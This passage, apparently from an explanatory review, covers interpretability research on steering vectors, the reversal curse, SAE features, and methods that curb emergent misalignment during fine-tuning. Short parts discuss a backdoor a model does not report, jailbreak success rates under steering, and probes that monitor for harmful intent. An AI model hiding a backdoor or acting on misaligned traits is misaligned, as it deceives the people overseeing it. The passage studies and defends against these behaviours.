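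They then trained a single vector to add to the layer's output, instead of using LoRA. Except on the backdoor task, the vector did as well as LoRA or better on questions that required the implied fact. For the city and function tasks, they added the vector only at the invented name, so inputs without that name were unaffected. They suggest that the model already has a representation of the city or the attitude to risk, which many of its circuits use, so training only has to activate it.

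Some results fit this account less well. The vectors for a given function differed considerably between training runs. They also had little in common with the obvious candidate, the difference between the model's activations for the function's real name and for its code name. A constant direction therefore describes the change simply, but it doesn't show that every run activated the same existing concept. In the backdoor task, both LoRA and the single vector produced the right behaviour with and without the trigger, but neither made the model reliably report that it had a backdoor.

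*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that training a single steering vector at one layer recovered, on six benchmarks, a substantial part of the reasoning improvement from full fine-tuning. This suggests that some reasoning training helps the model make better use of abilities it already has.

### The reversal curse

Other facts spread surprisingly little. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes their test with invented people. After training on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", models given only the description were no more likely to produce her name than random words.

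Probability theory links the two directions:

P(name | description) = P(description | name) × P(name) / P(description)

If the first factor on the right rises and the other two stay the same, the left side must rise too. But a language model doesn't calculate one of these probabilities from the other. Standard training adjusts it to predict each token from the tokens before it, so training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington makes the description more likely after the name without making the name more likely after the description.

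Later work supports this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained partly to fill in gaps using the text on both sides. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. A change to Llama's fine-tuning raised its score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases in their normal order. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

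The reversal curse is therefore a limit of one way of training, not of neural networks in general. Training on more ordinary text doesn't remove it, because many facts are rare and may appear in only one order. In 2026, researchers were still studying how training in both directions affects it, for example in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*.

"City 12345" may have generalised when Daphne Barrington did not because the model already represented the city. If City 12345 is London, the model has already learned many facts about London in both directions, and the fine-tuning only has to connect a new name to them. For an invented director, the model has only the one link it was taught. This fits Balesni and colleagues' finding that Llama 3 8B combined new facts better with old ones than with other new ones from separate documents.

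## Can knowledge of features improve a model on hard tasks?

If fine-tuning often works by strengthening features a model already has, knowing those features might let researchers control what the model learns during fine-tuning. Researchers have also used features to correct a trained classifier, to guide a model while it generates text and to choose training data. To be worth the effort, these methods have to outperform simpler ones that need no knowledge of features, such as a well-written prompt or a classifier trained on labelled examples.

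### Removing a misleading cue

When two properties always occur together in its training data, a classifier can easily learn the wrong one. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built an extreme case from short professional biographies. They trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so nothing in the data showed whether the classifier should learn profession or gender. They trained one classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M and another on those of Gemma-2-2B, then tested both on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that used only gender would get 50% of these right.

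Their method, SHIFT, first finds the SAE features that most influence the classifier's answers. There were 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted, and judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to profession. Some of these promoted words associated with women. The researchers then set the irrelevant features to zero and, in an optional last step, retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies.

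The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Method | Pythia: all | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: all | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 86.7% |
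| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

With retraining, SHIFT did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used no biographies of male nurses or female professors. Retraining on biased data didn't bring the bias back because the gender features were still switched off. The concept bottleneck, a simpler method, gives the classifier only a measure of how closely a biography matches each concept on a list. It achieved much of the same improvement, especially in Gemma.

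Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons but could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to pick the neurons most responsible for the gender bias, removing them worked much less well than removing features, because the same neurons also helped to identify professions. However, they removed 55 neurons to match the 55 features, and removing that many neurons is a much smaller change. In their experiment on a grammar task, it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of Pythia's performance, while 100 features explained most of it.

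The result is good evidence that a person can correct a classifier by reading its features. But the researchers had created the gender bias themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone would notice a bias they weren't expecting. Success also depends on the SAE. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses a benchmark based on SHIFT and reports that scores vary with how researchers train the SAE and how many features it keeps active.

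### Changing what fine-tuning teaches

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea during training in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, begins by comparing a model's activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning. A person or another model examines the main directions of change, or the SAE features involved, and picks out those that represent an unwanted concept. The researchers then fine-tune the original model again, removing these directions at a few layers:

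h′ = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are the unwanted directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Because the researchers remove these directions from h during training, a change to the weights that only moves h along them can't affect the model's answer. It therefore can't reduce the training error, so training doesn't favour it. The researchers stop removing the directions after training.

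Preventative steering, from *Persona Vectors* by Chen and colleagues (2025), does the opposite and adds the unwanted trait during training:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a persona vector, a direction for a character trait, and α sets its strength. According to *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), the vector for "evil", for example, is the model's average activation when its instructions describe an evil assistant minus its average when they describe a helpful one. Computing the vector requires a description of the trait but no SAE.

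Adding a trait during training can prevent the model from learning it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model could fit a set of harmful answers by moving its activations 5 units along the "evil" direction. If the researchers add those 5 units, training doesn't need to change the weights to produce that shift. When they later remove the vector, the model's activations return to where they started. If they had added 7 units, training might have changed the weights to move the activations 2 units the other way.

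Neither method changes the training examples. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models that Casademunt and colleagues tested. A better test is whether the model still learns what it should, since it is easy to prevent a bad trait by preventing useful learning too.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine training sets that each taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. One set contained reckless advice about extreme sports translated into French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. Among the existing methods, preventative steering gave one of the better trade-offs between the two traits on average, and CAFT did worse. However, the averages are uncertain, and the results varied a lot between training sets. The researchers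 also modified CAFT by taking the unwanted directions from a model trained separately on the unwanted trait, so they did not test the original method exactly.

Simpler methods are strong alternatives. In inoculation prompting, developers include an instruction to misbehave in the training prompts and leave it out afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes this as easier to use than CAFT or preventative steering because only the prompts change. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a result in which inoculation prompting cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, but recommends stopping fine-tuning early. Neither method requires access to the model's activations.

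Inoculation prompting has weaknesses that methods based on activations may avoid. Riché and colleagues found that the unwanted behaviour could return when a later prompt resembled the training instruction, even if that prompt told the model not to be evil. The method also fails when no prompt can produce the unwanted trait. In three such cases, inoculation prompting was among the worst methods, while preventative steering worked well in two of them.

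However, Riché and colleagues' own method had the best average trade-offs. They trained a small set of extra weights to produce the unwanted trait, attached these weights during the main fine-tuning, and then removed them. This uses the same principle as preventative steering but doesn't require finding a feature or direction. Its advantage over the best existing methods may be small, given how uncertain the averages are.

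### The cost to other abilities

Preventative steering seems to do little harm to general ability. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested it on three models and two traits, hallucination and sycophancy, and found almost no change in coherence or in scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

But steering did change when the models refused requests. Steering against hallucination lowered the success rate of attacks on harmful requests by 39 to 85 percentage points, a much larger effect than it had on hallucination itself. The vector therefore affected more than the trait it was named after. The attack success rate doesn't measure whether the models also became more reluctant to answer legitimate questions. With sycophancy, the changes were small, and some models became safer on one benchmark but less safe on another.

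CAFT carries a different risk, because a direction that represents an unwanted concept may also contain information the model needs. In Nadaf's experiment, removing the reckless-speaker directions also kept the model from learning the advice in its training data. That advice was harmful, but CAFT could also keep a model from learning something useful.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore proposes to leave the model's existing use of a concept alone and prevent fine-tuning from adding to it. If W is a weight matrix and ΔW is the change from fine-tuning, the method requires

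uᵀ(ΔW)v = 0

where u and v are the directions through which W uses the concept. For example, a model could go on using what it knows about gender where that is relevant, but fine-tuning could not make it rely on gender more through this connection.

### Steering a model through a maths problem

CAFT and preventative steering are meant to stop a model from getting worse. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model better at reasoning in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They started with pairs of models, each made up of a base model, trained only to predict text, and a reasoning model that developers had made by training that base model further.

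The researchers trained an SAE with only 5 to 15 features on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence of its solutions. Each feature stood for a type of reasoning step, such as checking a result. For each type, they trained a vector. Adding this vector to the base model's activations made the base model more likely to write what the reasoning model would have written.

They then combined the two models into a hybrid. At each token, the hybrid compares their predictions. If these agree, it writes that token. If they differ, the SAE identifies which type of step the reasoning model is taking, the hybrid adds the corresponding vector to the base model, and the base model writes the token. The score is the share of the gap between the two models that the hybrid closes:

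recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

The type of further training made a large difference. The table compares three reasoning models made from Qwen2.5-32B on MATH500, a set of 500 difficult maths problems:

| Reasoning model | Further training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitating a stronger model's solutions | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
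| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

On three sets of maths problems, recovery averaged about 76% for the four models trained only with reinforcement learning and about 11% for the other five. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while imitation teaches it new ones.

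This suggests that steering helps mostly by eliciting abilities the base model already had. Both the vectors and their timing mattered. In two of the models trained with reinforcement learning, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28% when the researchers chose the type of step at random, and random vectors made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

It is less clear how much of the reasoning the base model did. The hybrid runs the reasoning model, which can usually solve the problem, at every token. Steering only 5% to 12% of tokens might still pass on enough information to produce the answers, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that it can't. If a 500-token solution has 50 steered tokens and there are 15 types of step, the choices could contain up to 50 × log₂ 15 ≈ 195 bits of information, whereas a three-digit answer contains about 10. However, nothing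 in the method is designed to transmit answers in this way.

Because the hybrid needs a reasoning model, it is also more useful as an experiment than as a way to improve a model. Anyone who can run the hybrid could use the reasoning model instead, which almost always does better. For the two largest models trained with reinforcement learning, recovery fell from about 90% on GSM8K word problems to between 49% and 60% on the two harder sets. This suggests that eliciting existing skills may explain less of the gain on harder problems, although the smaller models showed no such drop.

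Finding a reasoning feature in a model doesn't show that the model has the corresponding skill. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a direction, computed from a base model's activations, that makes the model's reasoning-finetuned version backtrack, meaning that it abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. The direction had no such effect on the base model, which apparently represented something relevant to backtracking without using it for that purpose.

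Changing how a model reasons is also easier than making it reason better. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that steering can make models trained by imitation backtrack more often, and can increase or decrease the uncertainty they express. More backtracking could help a model catch mistakes it would otherwise miss, but it could also make the model abandon a correct solution.

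Less evidence supports steering with SAE features directly. Venhoff and colleagues used their SAE to decide which type of step to encourage, but trained separate vectors to do the steering, because an SAE finds directions that account for variation in the activations, and these may not be the directions that cause a behaviour. Zhao and colleagues repaired a wrong calculation by adjusting a single learned feature, which shows that this can work, but the example was hand-picked.

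### Choosing training data by its features

Features can also help before training begins. Developers often have far more fine-tuning examples than they need, and training on fewer takes less compute. In November 2026, two papers proposed using SAE features to select the examples.

*Follow the Features* (2026) runs the whole dataset through a language model with an SAE. It ranks the features by how strongly they activate, how their activations are distributed and how much they affect the SAE's output, and uses these rankings to select examples. The paper compares this method with random selection, existing selection methods and training on the full dataset. Developers can select data with one model and train another, so they don't need to build an SAE for every new model.

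*H-MSAE* (2026) aims for variety. It converts each conversation into concepts at several levels of detail, then looks for a set of good examples that covers as many concepts as possible, with each repeat of a concept counting for less. In a simple version, a concept that appears in n selected examples would score √n. The first example would add 1 to the total, the second about 0.41 and the tenth about 0.16, so an example of a rare concept would soon add more than another example of a common one.

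These methods need features to describe text well, but not to explain how a model reasons, so a good result would be only weak evidence that understanding a model's internals improves the model. Vetter and colleagues' experiment with web documents also shows that training on texts that strongly activate a feature doesn't always produce the related behaviour. *Follow the Features* leaves open how the selected features relate to what a model learns.

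Features have helped researchers find faults in a dataset. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind were building a set of harmful and harmless requests when they noticed that a feature for question marks separated the two groups very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. A classifier trained on this data could have learned to detect question marks instead of harm, so the team removed such differences. They say they might never have noticed the problem with ordinary classifiers alone, but they add that another team found similar faults with simpler methods.

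### Steering compared with prompting

The best-known negative result on steering comes from Wu and colleagues' benchmark, *AxBench* (2025). A model has to follow an ordinary instruction, such as writing a poem, while including a given concept, such as baseball. Another model rates the text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings:

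score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

A text with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a single rating of 0 makes the overall score 0. This penalises a common failure of steering, in which the model keeps mentioning the concept but stops making sense. Wu and colleagues found that even simple methods outperformed SAEs, and that asking for the concept in the prompt worked best by a wide margin.

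Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that poorly chosen features explain much of this. The original study relied on feature labels written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. They selected features that were active on most posts with a particular tag and on few others, and that had a clear effect on the model's output. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature.

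With these changes, SAE steering came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA fine-tuning but remained behind prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That may excuse SAE steering's lower score, but a developer who wants text on a particular topic will still prompt the model for it.

Their reply also gives up some of the appeal of SAEs, because they need labels to select features, whereas an SAE is supposed to find concepts without labelled examples. They also kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so the result shows how well steering works when a good feature exists, but not how often a good feature exists.

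### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues chose a task on which they expected SAEs to do well. They trained classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's activations to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful, then tested them on new kinds of request and on jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They expected that an ordinary linear probe, which can use every direction in the activations, would pick up accidental patterns in the training data, while a classifier limited to a few SAE features would have to rely on the concept itself.

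Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar requests, with an AUC above 0.999. Classifiers using one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data well. Those using about 20 did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was information that the SAE had lost. When a linear probe was trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar requests and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. As in attribution graphs, the missing information mattered most on inputs unlike the training data.

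Smith and colleagues suggest several other explanations. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may not have learned the right concepts cleanly. The SAE may also represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones, in which case limiting the number of features would not favour the meaningful ones. They could not tell which explanation was right. This experiment and other negative results led them to give SAE research a lower priority.

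In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion across many datasets. SAE classifiers sometimes beat standard ones on a particular dataset, but adding them to a collection of standard classifiers did not consistently improve results. According to Smith and colleagues, SAEs had an advantage only when many training labels were wrong, or possibly when there were few examples.

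These results are evidence against current SAEs more than against using a model's internals. Linear probes also read internal activations, and Smith and colleagues think they could already be a way to monitor models for unsafe behaviour with little compute. A probe learns its direction from labelled examples, whereas an SAE has to find useful directions without information about the task. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data where those features were known.

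Better methods for finding features might therefore do better on practical tasks. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by the same researchers as the many-dataset comparison, says it is reasonable to keep working on more ambitious versions of SAEs, but distinguishes this from believing that current ones work well. Smith and colleagues still recommend SAEs for exploring unexpected behaviour, where nobody yet knows what to label. The size of the SAE may also matter. When Venhoff and colleagues retrained one of their very small SAEs from different starting values, 93% of the features matched between runs, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large SAEs.

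### Complex and ambiguous tasks

There is very little evidence that knowledge of features makes models better at complex tasks that call for judgement. SHIFT improved a model's choice between two professions, and Venhoff and colleagues tested their hybrids on maths problems with definite answers. They note that their types of reasoning step lean towards mathematics, so the method is hard to evaluate on other subjects. The experiments on preventative steering and CAFT measured whether models avoided a bad trait and kept a simple good one, such as answering in French, but not whether they gave wiser advice.

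SHIFT would be hard to extend to such tasks because it requires someone to decide which features are irrelevant. Gender shouldn't affect whether a biography describes a professor, so removing the gender features is safe. In medicine, though, a patient's sex may be essential to one diagnosis and misleading in another. Pregnancy was the strongest evidence for pre-eclampsia in the case that Lindsey and colleagues traced, but the same model might give it too much weight when a patient has an unrelated injury. Removing the pregnancy features would correct the answer about the injury but ruin the pre-eclampsia diagnosis. Someone would instead have to change when the model uses those features, which requires understanding the circuit around them. Circuits made of whole components are too similar across tasks to allow such a precise change.

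The steering results have a related limit. A vector can make a model check its work more often, but on an ambiguous question the hard part may be identifying what to check. Reviewing a contract, for example, might require spotting that two clauses conflict only under unusual conditions. If the model has never learned to recognise such conflicts, steering it to check more often won't teach it to.

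A fair test would use cases that experts have graded, including some where they disagree, and hold back unfamiliar cases for the final comparison. One team would try to improve the model using its features, while another would spend the same time and money on prompts, extra examples or ordinary fine-tuning. The test would also check whether the first team's changes made the model worse at other tasks. Of these experiments, the one on detecting harmful intent comes closest to such a test, because people can disagree about what counts as harmful. In that experiment, a simple probe trained on labelled examples beat the SAE features.
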